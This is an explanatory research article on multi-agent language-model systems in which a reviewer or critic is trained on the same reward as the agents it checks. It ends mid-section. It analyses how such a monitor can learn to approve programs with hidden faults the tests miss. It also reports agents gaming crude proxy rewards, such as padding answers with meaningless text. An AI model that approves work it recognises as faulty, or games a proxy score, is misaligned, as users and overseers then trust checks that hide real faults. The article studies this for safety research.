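# Monitors and verifiers trained on the same loss as the agents they check

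## How a checking agent comes to share a loss with the agents it checks

A multi-agent system splits one task among several language models, called agents, each with its own instructions and its own view of the work. One plans, another writes, another searches the web, and very often one checks what the others have produced. Builders add a checking agent for much the same reason that firms employ auditors. People are bad at finding the faults in their own work, and those who will use the work have no time to look for them.

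For some years, most such teams relied on prompting alone. A builder told one finished model to write and another to review, without training either further. Builders now also train whole teams by reinforcement learning, which requires a score to improve. The agents that do the work can usually be scored on whether the program ran or the answer was right. It is less clear how to score the checking agent, and the easy choice is to reuse the team's existing score, so that every agent, including the checker, gets credit when the final output scores well. The worry is that training on this score can teach a checker to let through work that it should stop.

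### A coder, a reviewer and a set of tests

Suppose a team of two agents writes software. A coding agent reads a description of the task and writes a program. A reviewing agent reads both and either approves the program, in which case it goes out, or flags it, in which case the coder revises it using the reviewer's comments. Once a program leaves the team, a script runs it against a set of tests, and the team scores 1 if the program passes them all and 0 otherwise.

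The coder is the *worker*, the agent whose output another agent checks. The reviewer is a *monitor*, the general word for any agent whose job is to judge a worker's output. A monitor that also writes advice for the worker to use is a *critic*, and one that returns a verdict or a score is a *verifier*. (Machine-learning papers often use "verifier" for the script that runs the tests as well. Here that script is the scorer.)

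Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, trained a very similar team on competition mathematics instead of code. A solver proposes a solution, and a verifier reviews it and ends with "approve" or "reject". If the verifier rejects the solution, the solver tries again, with at most two rounds in all. A rule then assigns 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. Both agents train on that number, less a small penalty for invalid actions. The verifier is prompted to check every step and to reject the solution if it detects any issue, but no part of the reward depends on whether it does so.

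### How a score changes a model

A *reward* is a number that training pushes up, and a *loss* is its negative, which training pushes down, so agents that share a reward also share a loss. Running unit tests on generated code is a standard source of reward, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives it as a typical example.

The usual way to train on such a number is a *policy-gradient* method. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and draws one at random, so a team that tries the same task eight times will produce eight different attempts. If two of them pass the tests, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes what the agents wrote in each passing attempt somewhat more probable, in proportion to the 0.75 by which it beat the average, and what they wrote in each failing attempt somewhat less probable, in proportion to the 0.25 by which it fell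 short.

An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) use this difference in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and give every agent in the team the same value. Feng and colleagues also divide the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards.

The agents' output includes the reviewer's verdicts, and the training procedure doesn't check whether those verdicts were correct. In *SRPO*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for teams in general. When an agent makes an early mistake and the team succeeds because others repair it, training can reinforce the mistake along with the repair. Similarly, a reviewer can get credit for approving a program it didn't read if the program happened to be fine, or lose credit for flagging a real fault if the coder botched the revision.

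Accidents of this kind tend to cancel out over thousands of attempts, leaving the average effect of each verdict on the score. Whether that average favours the right verdict depends on what the score measures.

### What the tests leave out

Almost any such score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, and some proxies are crude. Liu and colleagues had two agents summarise Reddit posts, and one part of the reward, meant to capture logical coherence, counted transition words. They describe their metrics as simple approximations, but the agents still train on them.

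Agents can quickly find the gaps in a proxy. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained groups of models to discuss a problem over several turns, and a separately trained scorer graded their answers. The agents began to give very short answers with little reasoning. The researchers then penalized answers under 50 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but on a language-inference task the agents reached that length with meaningless text. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on the quality of the reasoning.

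Tests for a program are a much better proxy than a count of transition words, but they are still a proxy. For example, a program that counts the days between two dates but ignores leap years can pass every test if none of them spans a 29 February. A real fault that the proxy misses is called a *hidden fault*.

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. It can approve a faulty program, which is a *missed fault*, or flag a sound one, which is a *false alarm*. Both depend on whether the program is correct, regardless of its test results. The leap-year program is faulty, so approving it is a missed fault even though the team scores 1, and flagging it is not a false alarm even though no revision can improve the score. A monitor's *discriminability* is how well it tells correct outputs from incorrect ones. Measuring it requires counting both kinds of error, because a reviewer that approves everything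 never raises a false alarm.

### Same score, same parameters, connected gradients

"Sharing" can mean several things in this field, and a team may have one of them without the others.

Two separate models can receive the same score. In half of their experiments, Feng and colleagues gave the solver and the verifier different models. Both agents received the same reward, but each agent's attempts updated only its own model. From here on, "shared loss" means one system-level score that trains both the worker and the monitor.

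Two roles can also share parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, so that one model acts as both coder and reviewer under different prompts. Builders like this because it saves memory, and it may reduce performance only slightly. In *UnityMAS-O*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared shared and separate models on a question-answering task that needed repeated searches. One 3-billion-parameter model in every role scored 0.522 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, while four separate models of that size scored 0.529.

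But agents that share parameters do not necessarily share a score. CURE, which *MAS-OPD* (2026) adapts as a baseline, trains a single model to write both programs and unit tests for them. When writing tests, the model is rewarded for tests that separate correct programs from incorrect ones, rather than for programs that pass.

In the remaining sense, agents share a loss through gradients, which record how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. If one neural network passes numbers straight into another, the gradient can run backwards through the receiving network and into the sending one, so the receiver's loss directly changes what the sender sends. Agents that exchange text normally have no such connection, because the gradient can't pass through the random choice of words. In *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), the agents share about as much as a text-based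 team can. Up to nine agents run on one set of parameters, and every token they write gets the same collective advantage, but the messages an agent receives from teammates carry no loss. In a team like this, the coder's results affect the reviewer's training through the score, with no direct path from one agent's text into the other's gradient.

### Why builders use one score for the whole team

The main attraction of a shared loss is that the task already provides a score for the team, so nobody has to label data for each role. To train a reviewer by itself, a builder needs a stock of programs, each reliably marked as faulty or sound. For a critic, the builder needs judgements of whether its advice was any good, which are harder to get.

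The labelling in *MAPoRL* illustrates the work that a shared loss can save. To train their scorer on school-level mathematics, Park and colleagues generated 100 solutions for each of 7,463 questions and marked them against the known answers. They then balanced the set so that every question had 20 correct and 20 incorrect solutions, writing extra ones where the model had not supplied enough. Labelling would be harder in a subject without an answer key. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that rewards for individual roles need careful manual design and may pull agents against each other, whereas a joint reward lets agents specialise as the task requires.

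The other attraction is that agents trained together can adapt to each other. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which collaboration is rewarded only after enough of it has accumulated. The best strategy they computed against a partner that collaborates at a fixed rate of 50, 60 or 70% tended to avoid collaboration. Two agents that both adapted collaborated far more. The same logic plausibly applies to code review, where a reviewer gains nothing by writing useful comments if the coder ignores them.

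Results from trained teams are consistent with this. *MARTI* (Zhang, Tian et al., 2026) compared debate between copies of a small Llama model with a majority vote among four independent answers, with the same computing budget for answering in both cases. Before training, debate averaged 19.5% on three mathematics benchmarks and voting averaged 20.4%. After training, debate reached 32.1%, while voting with a model trained alone reached 30.0%.

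This is good evidence for training agents together, but weaker evidence for giving them all the same reward, because neither *MARTI* nor *MAPoRL* quite does that. In *MARTI*'s mathematical debates, a rule marks each agent's answer against the correct one, and the framework can then adjust the mark based on the agent's record in earlier rounds. One of the reward rules in *MAPoRL* combines the scorer's grade for an agent's current answer with the average grade of all the agents' later answers. Park and colleagues call such rewards aligned but not fully identical. The scorer in *MAPoRL* was also trained beforehand on labelled answers, so it is a monitor with its own objective rather than a member of the team.

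Other designs come closer to the reviewer's situation. *UnityMAS-O* has a coding team in which a planner and a coder produce a program, a script tests it, and a critic called the reflector advises on the next attempt. The first planner and coder receive the test score as their reward. The reflector and the planner and coder who make the next attempt all receive the change in test score between the two attempts. The reflector therefore gets no credit for a first draft that was already good, but it still receives the same reward as the planner and coder it advises. Under this scheme, with 8-billion-parameter models, the share of held-out problems on which the final program passed every test rose from 29.0% to 73.8%.

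*Stronger-MAS* (2025) moves further from a single score by adding a local reward for each role to the team's reward. The coder's reward depends mostly on the fraction of reference tests its program passes, with a tenth each for compiling and for running without a crash. The tester's reward draws on coverage reports and on mutation reports, which record whether its tests catch errors planted on purpose.

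Training every agent on one unmodified team score is only one design among many, and Zarov and colleagues note that few methods for language models use it. But it takes the least work to set up, and adding agents or roles does not make it harder to specify.

### The claim

The claim examined here is that a monitor trained only on the system's score will drift towards whichever verdict raises that score. If approving faulty work scores better on average than flagging it, training would push the monitor towards approving it, even when the monitor can recognise the fault.

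The claim concerns a reviewer that knows about leap years but has learned to approve work containing the leap-year fault, because flagging such faults never raised the score in training. This differs from the familiar complaint that models are poor reviewers. If a reviewer misses the fault because it does not know about leap years, a better model can fix the problem. A more capable model would not fix a reviewer that has learned to approve the fault, and could make the problem worse if it learns faster which faults the tests miss. Ordinary policy-gradient updates can produce this behavior without any intention to deceive or any agreement between the agents.

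A shared score does not always drive out checking. In *Avalon-M1*, which used a single collective reward, the share of teams in which at least one agent reviewed a teammate's work and gave a verdict rose from 40% to 67% during training. These figures don't measure the quality of the verdicts, which could have worsened even as reviewing became more common.

Some checkers also stop checking for reasons other than a shared loss. Feng and colleagues trained a second team to answer questions. A verifier at the top decided whether the evidence so far was sufficient or a search agent should look for more. In one configuration, with a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each of the three roles, the team learned never to search, and its average accuracy was 28.0%. The researchers traced this failure, which resembles a monitor learning to approve everything, to unstable updates that arise when one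 average reward serves as the baseline for agents that act at different rates. With a separate baseline for each agent, accuracy reached 43.8%. The verifier was trained on the team's outcome in both runs, so the shared score cannot by itself explain why the team stopped searching.

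## When approving gives a lower loss than flagging

The argument for expecting a monitor to drift towards approval runs as follows:

1. Designers need a monitor most for hidden faults, because the tests catch the others anyway.
2. When a program has a hidden fault, flagging it earns a lower score than approving it.
3. Training makes a monitor more likely to give whichever verdict earns the higher score.
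4. So training pushes the monitor to approve the very programs that designers most need it to flag.

Each premise holds for some systems, but each also has exceptions, and these determine how much a builder should worry.

### An example with numbers

These numbers are invented for illustration. The coder and reviewer still score 1 when the program passes the tests and 0 otherwise. A program revised after a flag passes with probability 0.7, and the extra round lowers the score by 0.05, so the average score after flagging is 0.65.

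Suppose a share *v* of the programs the reviewer finds suspicious would fail the tests. Approving a suspicious program scores 1 − *v* on average, so flagging scores higher only when *v* is above 0.35.

Early in training the coder is weak, and *v* might be 0.6. Approving then scores 0.40, which is 0.25 less than flagging. Later, when the coder has learned to pass the tests and *v* has fallen to 0.1, approving scores 0.90, which is 0.25 more than flagging. The verdict that scores best has changed from flagging to approving, even if the reviewer is still as good at spotting suspicious code.

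*v* counts failed tests rather than faults. Suppose that 10 of 100 suspicious programs would fail the tests, 40 have hidden faults and 50 are sound. Approving all 100 earns 90 points and flagging all 100 earns 65, even though half of them are faulty. Some of the fall in *v* may come from the coder replacing faults that the tests catch with faults that they miss.

A reviewer that can predict the test results does better still. It flags the 10 programs that would fail, approves the other 90, and scores 96.5. Its flags are all correct, but it adds nothing to the tests because it lets through all 40 hidden faults.

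The switch to approval may not happen. If a revision passes with probability *q* and adds *c* to the loss, flagging gives a lower loss than approving when *v* is above 1 − *q* + *c*. A coder that gets better at writing programs probably also gets better at revising them, which raises *q* and lowers this threshold. If *q* were 0.9 and *c* were 0.05, the threshold would be 0.15. With *v* at 0.1, approving would still give the lower loss, but by only 0.05.

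*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar result for a model that revised its own answers. Researchers had it answer each question twice and trained only the second attempt, expecting the model to learn to correct its mistakes. Instead, it became strongly biased against changing its answer. The experiment had no separate monitor, so it is only an analogy, but it shows that training on the final result can discourage revision.

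### How many faults the tests miss

Hidden faults are common enough in software to matter. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects, with tests that the projects' own developers wrote. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches (proposed code changes) from 30 leading agents. All of these patches had passed the original tests, but the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%.

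One task came from Django, a framework for building websites. The code had to send a database password to another program through a channel that accepts only text. The original test used only a text password, so it passed 25 patches that would have failed on a password stored as a number.

The true share of hidden faults is uncertain. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two lower estimates from earlier studies of the SWE-bench family, 7.8% and 12.75%. Stronger tests can also reject good patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues found 53 tasks where their new tests depended on details of one solution. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation, but the figure of 2,184 still relies on the remaining tests being fair.

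Human reviewers are stricter. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation group METR, four maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 patches by agents from 2024 and 2025. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had actually merged. Many of the rejections were for style and code quality, so half is too high an estimate of how many patches had hidden faults in the ordinary sense, though a builder may well want a reviewer to catch bad style too.

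Mathematical solutions can have hidden faults too, and one appears in a transcript that Feng and colleagues include to illustrate their solver and verifier. In the problem, two perpendicular diameters divide a disk into quarters, and 25 more lines each join random points in two different quarters. The solver must find the expected number of regions. It first answers 379, which the verifier rejects, and then gives the correct answer, 204.

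However, the working behind the second answer is wrong. The solver counts an expected 25 crossings between the new lines and the diameters instead of 33⅓, and 150 crossings among the new lines instead of 141⅔. The two errors cancel exactly, so the solution gets full marks under a rule that grades only the final answer.

In the same transcript, however, the verifier's rejection of 379 was valuable, even though an answer key would also have caught the mistake. Teams train on problems with known answers, but their users will mostly ask questions that have no answer key. A monitor that catches only the faults the scorer would have caught is therefore still useful when the scorer is available only during training. The claim that designers need a monitor mainly for hidden faults is strongest where the tests also run on the finished product.

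### What a flag puts at risk

When a program has a hidden fault, approving it already earns the full score, so flagging it cannot raise the score. Flagging lowers the score if the extra round carries a penalty, or if the revision might fail a test that the original passed.

Revisions sometimes break working code. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), standard coding agents edited their files after more than half of the mistaken complaints they received, and introduced new errors into code that had worked. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) makes the related point that, with repeated revision, an agent can find a correct solution at some point on more tasks but finish with one on fewer. A complaint about a hidden fault is valid, but it creates the same risk to the score because the coder has to change code that already passes.

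When the tests are certain to miss a fault, flagging it can at best score the same as approving. Both verdicts would score 1 if revisions carried no penalty and never broke anything.

In *MarsRL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) describe a case where a solver gets the right answer, a verifier wrongly flags it, and a third agent, the corrector, produces the right answer anyway. A shared reward then gives the verifier credit for a false alarm. They treat this as noise and avoid it by scoring the verifier separately. Even under a shared reward, though, approving the solution would have earned the full reward with certainty, so approving is better on average than flagging unless the corrector never spoils a right answer.

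Tests that are too strict are an exception to the drift towards approval. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit of the harder benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests checked too little, but others rejected working programs for lacking details that the task had never mentioned. On a task like that, approving a sound program earns 0 and flagging it might earn something, so a shared loss trains the reviewer to raise false alarms, which is also bad.

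### Why a monitor that rarely flags is slow to start again

Training favours the verdict with the higher score, and the strength of this effect can be calculated. In the simplest model of a policy, each action has an adjustable number called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to 1. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the gradient for each logit as the action's probability times its advantage over the average reward.

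Suppose a monitor flags with probability *m*, flagging earns *F* and approving earns *A*. The average reward is *mF* + (1 − *m*)*A*, so the gradient for flagging is

*m* × [*F* − *mF* − (1 − *m*)*A*] = *m*(1 − *m*)(*F* − *A*).

The sign depends only on *F* − *A*, the difference in reward.

The size of the gradient also depends on *m*(1 − *m*), which is 0.25 when the monitor flags half the time but only 0.0099 when it flags 1% of the time. So for any given advantage of flagging over approving, training pushes a monitor that has almost stopped flagging about 25 times less strongly to resume.

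Suppose the designers notice the leap-year gap and repair the tests, so that every program with a leap-year fault now fails. In the example, flagging such a program used to earn 0.35 less than approving it, and now earns 0.65 more. How much training a reviewer needs to get back to flagging half of these programs depends on how many it still flags. By the formula, a reviewer that flags 1% needs about eight times as much training as one that flags 10%, and a reviewer that flags 0.1% needs about 76 times as much as the one that flags 10%.

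Those ratios assume that training follows the exact gradient. Real training estimates the gradient from samples, which may not include a rare flag. Feng and colleagues drew eight attempts at each task. If each attempt contains one verdict and the reviewer flags 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight will contain no flag to compare with the approvals.

Mei and colleagues prove that a policy trained with exact gradients eventually learns the best action. After *t* steps, its reward falls short of the maximum by at most 1/(*c*²*t*), where *c* is the lowest probability the policy gives the best action during training. Recovery is therefore guaranteed in this simple model, but it may be very slow. Designers can speed it up with an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. The policy then converges exponentially fast, but to a somewhat more random mixture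 of actions.

Results for language models suggest that the bonus may not be enough. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected gradient for an input nearly vanishes when almost all of the model's outputs earn about the same reward, even if a rare output would earn much more. Neither an entropy bonus nor a higher learning rate solved the problem in the paper's experiments.

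A little supervised training, in which the model imitates good examples, did help. On some datasets, supervised training on only 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. A builder could plausibly get a silent reviewer to flag again in the same way, by training it to imitate a small set of correct flags. But if the score still favoured approval, further training on that score would gradually undo this.

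### When a shared loss teaches flagging

The example so far has given every revision a 0.7 chance of passing, whether or not the original program passed. A careful coder would do better. Suppose revision still fixes 70% of failing programs but leaves 95% of passing programs passing. With the same penalty of 0.05, flagging gives a lower loss than approving whenever *v* is above about 0.13, rather than 0.35.

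Better instructions can teach coding agents some of this care. Before replying to a complaint, an agent using the *Thinking-in-Bets* method records which claims about its code it has tested. It can then ask for a concrete failing case instead of rewriting code that works. The method cut unnecessary file edits by 38% to 60%, so a reviewer's false alarms would do much less harm. A reviewer would still earn less by flagging a fault that the tests are certain to miss than by approving it (0.90 against 1 in the example), but the incentive to approve would be weaker.

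Faults that the tests catch only some of the time are a more important exception. A reviewer usually can't see the tests and may not know whether they include a 29 February. Suppose they do in 60% of the tasks that involve dates. Using the original numbers, approving a leap-year fault then earns 0.40 on average and flagging it earns 0.65. Training therefore pushes the reviewer to flag leap-year faults even in the 40% of tasks where the tests would miss them.

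So it matters a lot whether the gaps in the tests are haphazard or systematic. If one project's tests don't cover leap years and another's don't cover empty files, the reviewer can learn about each fault from the projects that do test for it. It can't learn this way about a fault that nearly all tests miss, such as confusing code. A reviewer might also learn to guess from the task description what the tests are likely to cover. It could then approve leap-year faults only where the tests are unlikely to catch them, and training on other projects would no longer help it flag those faults.

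### If the shared loss were exactly right

A respectable body of theory, however, gives reason to expect a reviewer to flag faults when it shares a score with the coder. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a *team* as a group of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs but different information. Pratt and Zeckhauser, in *Incentive-Based Decentralization*, draw on the theory of teams that Marschak and Radner published in 1972 and observe that members who fully share their interests have an automatic incentive to cooperate. A coder and a reviewer with one score are in this position, playing a *common-payoff game*, in which all players receive the same payoff. It is hard to see why the reviewer would hide a fault from the coder when fixing it would benefit both.

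Research on *cheap talk*, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect anyone's payoff, leads to the same conclusion. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. When their interests differ, the sender reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies. Communication can become more informative as their interests converge. If their interests are identical, the sender gains nothing by being vague, so full honesty is an equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

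The coding example fits this if the team earns 1 for a program that is correct, rather than for one that passes the tests. Approving a known fault then earns 0, and flagging it earns 0.65 if a revised program has the same 0.7 chance of being correct. Approving a sound program still earns 1. Half of the 100 suspicious programs were faulty, so approving them all now earns 50 and flagging them all earns 65. The reviewer and the coder still share a loss, but the reviewer now lowers it by flagging.

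This reply is correct but limited, and it changes what the original argument can establish. Sharing a loss harms a monitor only when the loss leaves out some faults, because the monitor was supposed to make up for that omission and instead inherits it.

Even with a perfect shared loss, the reviewer should sometimes approve a program that may be faulty. If a program has a 20% chance of being faulty, approving it earns 0.80, which is better than the 0.65 from flagging it. Approval therefore means that another revision isn't worthwhile, and a user who took it to mean "correct" would be wrong about one in five such programs. Cheap-talk games also have more than one equilibrium. If the coder ignores the reviewer's comments, the reviewer gains nothing by making them informative, and if the comments are uninformative, the coder is right to ignore them. The theory shows that honest reporting can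 be optimal, but not that two agents learning together will arrive at it.

The larger difficulty is obtaining such a loss at all. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls an always-correct verifier an unattainable oracle, and notes that even human judges disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgements. If builders had an oracle that was practical to run on every program, they could reject the faulty ones directly. They might still want a critic to explain how to fix a program, but they would hardly need a reviewer to tell whether it was faulty.

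*Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying claims in networks of agents, describes the resulting regress. Tests miss bugs, so they are an incomplete standard for judging a reviewer. Improving the tests means either solving the problem the reviewer was meant to solve or finding a stronger judge, whose accuracy then needs checking.

This problem may be avoidable in one case, when an accurate score exists but arrives too late to use on each new program. After a year of bug reports, for example, a company might know fairly well which of its old programs were faulty. It could train a coder and a reviewer together on those old tasks, scoring them against the reported faults, and then use the reviewer on new programs the day they are written. In this case, training on a shared loss could make the reviewer honest about the kinds of faults that users eventually notice and report.

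## Critics rewarded by the final answer rather than by their verdict

Answers to school mathematics problems can be scored more exactly than software, because a script can compare each answer with the known one. They are therefore a cleaner test of whether a critic rewarded by an accurate score will learn to flag faults.

The usual experiment is a loop of answer, critique and revision, much like the coder and reviewer's. A script grades the revised answer, and the critic's reward depends on that grade rather than on its own verdict.

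A critic in this loop needs both discriminability and *helpfulness*, meaning that its advice leads the worker to a better answer. It can have one without the other. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write, criticise and revise web pages. In two critiques, the model correctly reported that visitors to a petition page could not sign. In only one did it find the cause, a confusion in the code between opening a petition and signing it, and only that critique led to a working page. In another case, the critic wrongly reported that message selection was broken. The revision changed a hidden checkbox that had no bearing on the reported problem, and the page still passed its tests, so a reward based on the revised page would not have penalised the false alarm.

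More accurate verdicts may do little to improve the final answer. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter critic supervised training on about 10,000 critiques. On problems from AIME 2025, a hard American mathematics competition, the critic's verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the worker's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critic often located an error but gave only vague suggestions for fixing it. This gives builders a reason to reward the critic for the revised answer directly.

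### Three rewards for a better answer

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The worker and the critic both started from Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers taught the worker to revise its answers in line with a critique, then froze it. They gave the critic some supervised training too, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

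They tried three rewards. Let *s*₁ be the mark for the first answer and *s*₂ the mark for the revised one, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The refinement reward is *s*₂. The difference reward is *s*₂ − *s*₁. The correction reward pays most for turning a wrong answer into a right one:

| First answer | Revised answer | Refinement reward | Difference reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
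| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The refinement and difference rewards made the critic *conservative*: it encouraged the worker to keep its answer, which protected right answers but did little to fix wrong ones. The correction reward made the critic *aggressive*, and the worker fixed more wrong answers but kept changing right ones to wrong ones. Under all three rewards, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

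The refinement and difference rewards had similar effects because the critic can't change *s*₁. The worker has already written its first answer when the critic reads it. Subtracting *s*₁ therefore lowers the reward for every critique of that answer by the same amount, and the best critique still earns the highest reward.

### Why the payoffs decide the direction

The correction reward can reverse the critic's behaviour. Without a critic, the worker answered about 66% of the GSM8K test questions correctly. Suppose that the worker keeps every approved answer, but when answers are flagged, it corrects 30% of the wrong ones and spoils 20% of the right ones (both rates are invented for this example).

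If a critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones flags everything, the worker repairs 10.2% of all answers and spoils 13.2%. Under the refinement reward, the critic then earns 0.03 less per question than it would by approving everything. Under the correction reward, it earns about 0.08 more, because a spoiled answer lowers the reward by only 0.2. The choice of reward therefore determines whether such a critic should flag everything or approve everything.

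A critic that could always tell right answers from wrong ones would do best under all three rewards by approving the right ones and flagging the wrong ones. Honest verdicts were therefore the best policy here, unlike in the case of hidden faults, but training failed to find it. The payoffs mattered because the critic was unsure which answers were right, and the rewards did too little to reduce that uncertainty.

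Xi and colleagues suggest that rewards based on the worker's answers target helpfulness and overlook discriminability. The critic gets feedback on its verdict only through the worker's next answer, which is a weak signal. In the example, correctly flagging a wrong answer raises the expected reward by 0.3 and correctly approving a right one raises it by 0.2, but random variation in the worker's revisions obscures both effects. A direct reward for a correct verdict would be 1 in either case.

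An experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides similar evidence. The researchers froze the worker and trained only the critic, using the true answers. When the reward depended on whether the critic's verdict was correct, the critic learned to classify answers reasonably well. When the reward depended on persuading a judge model of the correct verdict, it learned slowly. The critic was capable of the task in both cases, but the second reward depended on how the judge reacted.

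The GSM8K result rules out two other explanations. The script marked final answers accurately, so the critic wasn't learning to exploit flaws in a proxy reward, and the worker was frozen, so it couldn't adapt to the critic. The outcome reward is therefore the likely cause, at least for one small model on one set of easy problems.

In their main experiments, Xi and colleagues trained outcome-only critics with CTRL, a method that Xie, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Across three mathematics datasets and two model sizes, these critics' verdict accuracy averaged 2.4 points higher than that of critics with supervised training alone. Outcome rewards seem to have taught the critics little about judging answers, rather than making them forget what they knew.

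The weakness was apparent on harder questions. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems that the critics had not trained on, a 72-billion-parameter worker was right 21.38% of the time. The CTRL critic's verdicts were right 21.13% of the time, almost exactly what a critic would score by approving every answer. The critic with only supervised training did little better, at 23.00%, so outcome training can't be the main cause of the low accuracy.

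### Rewarding the verdict first

Xi and colleagues' remedy has two stages. In the first, the critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict on the worker's original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the revision. In the second, it receives the refinement reward plus a weighted share of the verdict reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic.

With Qwen2.5-7B as both worker and critic, the two-stage method raised the worker's accuracy over having no critic by an average of 9.02 points on the three datasets used in training and 5.70 points on two others. The outcome-only CTRL critic raised it by about 5.1 and 3.3 points, so the two-stage method added 3.9 and 2.5. Verdict accuracy improved more, and on the training datasets it was 12.2 points higher than after supervised training alone, averaged over both model sizes.

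The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the 3-billion-parameter critic reached 68.2% verdict accuracy after the first stage. When the second stage used the outcome reward alone, without the verdict reward or the penalty for drifting, accuracy fell to 61.6%, about where it had been before reinforcement learning. With both included, it rose to 69.9%. On the MATH dataset, the outcome reward alone lowered accuracy by only one point, from 78.7% to 77.7%, while the full method raised it to 82.8%.

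Another of their tests gives a rough idea of how much of this is noise. They swapped the refinement reward for the difference reward in the second stage, which should not change the results on average, but the worker's final accuracy on AQuA fell from 56.7% to 53.9%. Dropping the verdict safeguards produced almost the same final accuracy, 53.5%, so that comparison shows little about whether the safeguards improve answers. The fall in verdict accuracy without the safeguards is harder to put down to chance, because swapping the rewards lowered verdict accuracy by only 1.5 points.

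The two-stage critic was still poor on hard problems. On TheoremQA with the large worker, its verdict accuracy was 46.63%, more than double the outcome-only critic's. But a critic that flagged every answer would have scored almost 79%.

Tang and colleagues tested the other half of the remedy, adding an outcome reward once the verdicts are good. Their critic earned this reward only for revisions of wrong answers that it had correctly flagged, so a false alarm could never earn it. When the critic had trained for 600 steps on verdicts alone, the worker solved 18.5% of the AIME 2025 problems after revision. Another 300 steps on verdicts raised this to 19.6%, while 300 steps with the outcome reward added raised it to 21.2%. With a stronger worker and critic, adding the outcome reward gained 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and nothing on two other test sets. The critic's advice probably matters less when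 the worker is good at working out its own corrections.

### The same comparison for web pages

Meng and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of these rewards, using a 9-billion-parameter model. The critic receives the list of requirements and the page's code but not the test results. Its verdict reward is its accuracy on broken requirements plus its accuracy on working ones, minus 1. When a page has both kinds, a critic that approves everything scores 0, which is no better than guessing. Under a plain accuracy reward, approving everything would earn 0.66 on the GSM8K answers above. The outcome reward is the average score of three revised pages minus the score of the original.

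They trained four versions and tested each on two benchmarks, WebRise and WebGen-Bench. Each cell gives the score of the first draft and then the score of the revised page:

| Critic's reward | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 36.9 → 40.5 | 26.6 → 33.2 |
| Outcome only | 34.3 → 38.0 | 22.7 → 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 37.3 → 39.5 | 29.1 → 33.2 |
| Verdict first, then both | 39.1 → 41.5 | 34.2 → 38.9 |

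This agrees with Xi and colleagues that rewarding the verdict first works best. But the outcome-only version beat the verdict-only one on WebGen-Bench, so it doesn't show that outcome rewards are worse than verdict rewards.

The table is also weaker evidence about critics than it looks, because the same parameters produce the drafts, critiques and revisions, so changing the critic's reward also changes the drafts. On WebGen-Bench, the staged version beat the outcome-only version by 11.5 points on first drafts but by only 4.3 on revised pages. Revision added 11.9 points in the outcome-only version and only 4.7 in the staged one, though worse drafts leave more to repair. Meng and colleagues compare the four versions using scores for the pages, not the critics' verdicts, so it is unclear whether the outcome-only critic was conservative or aggressive.

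They also adapted Critique-RL to web pages, keeping its separate, frozen worker. It scored 33.8 on WebRise and 28.5 on WebGen-Bench, while the same loop with no training scored 32.8 and 31.1. Methods often do worse when rivals reimplement them, but these results are still some reason to doubt that the two-stage recipe transfers easily.

### Outcome rewards that worked

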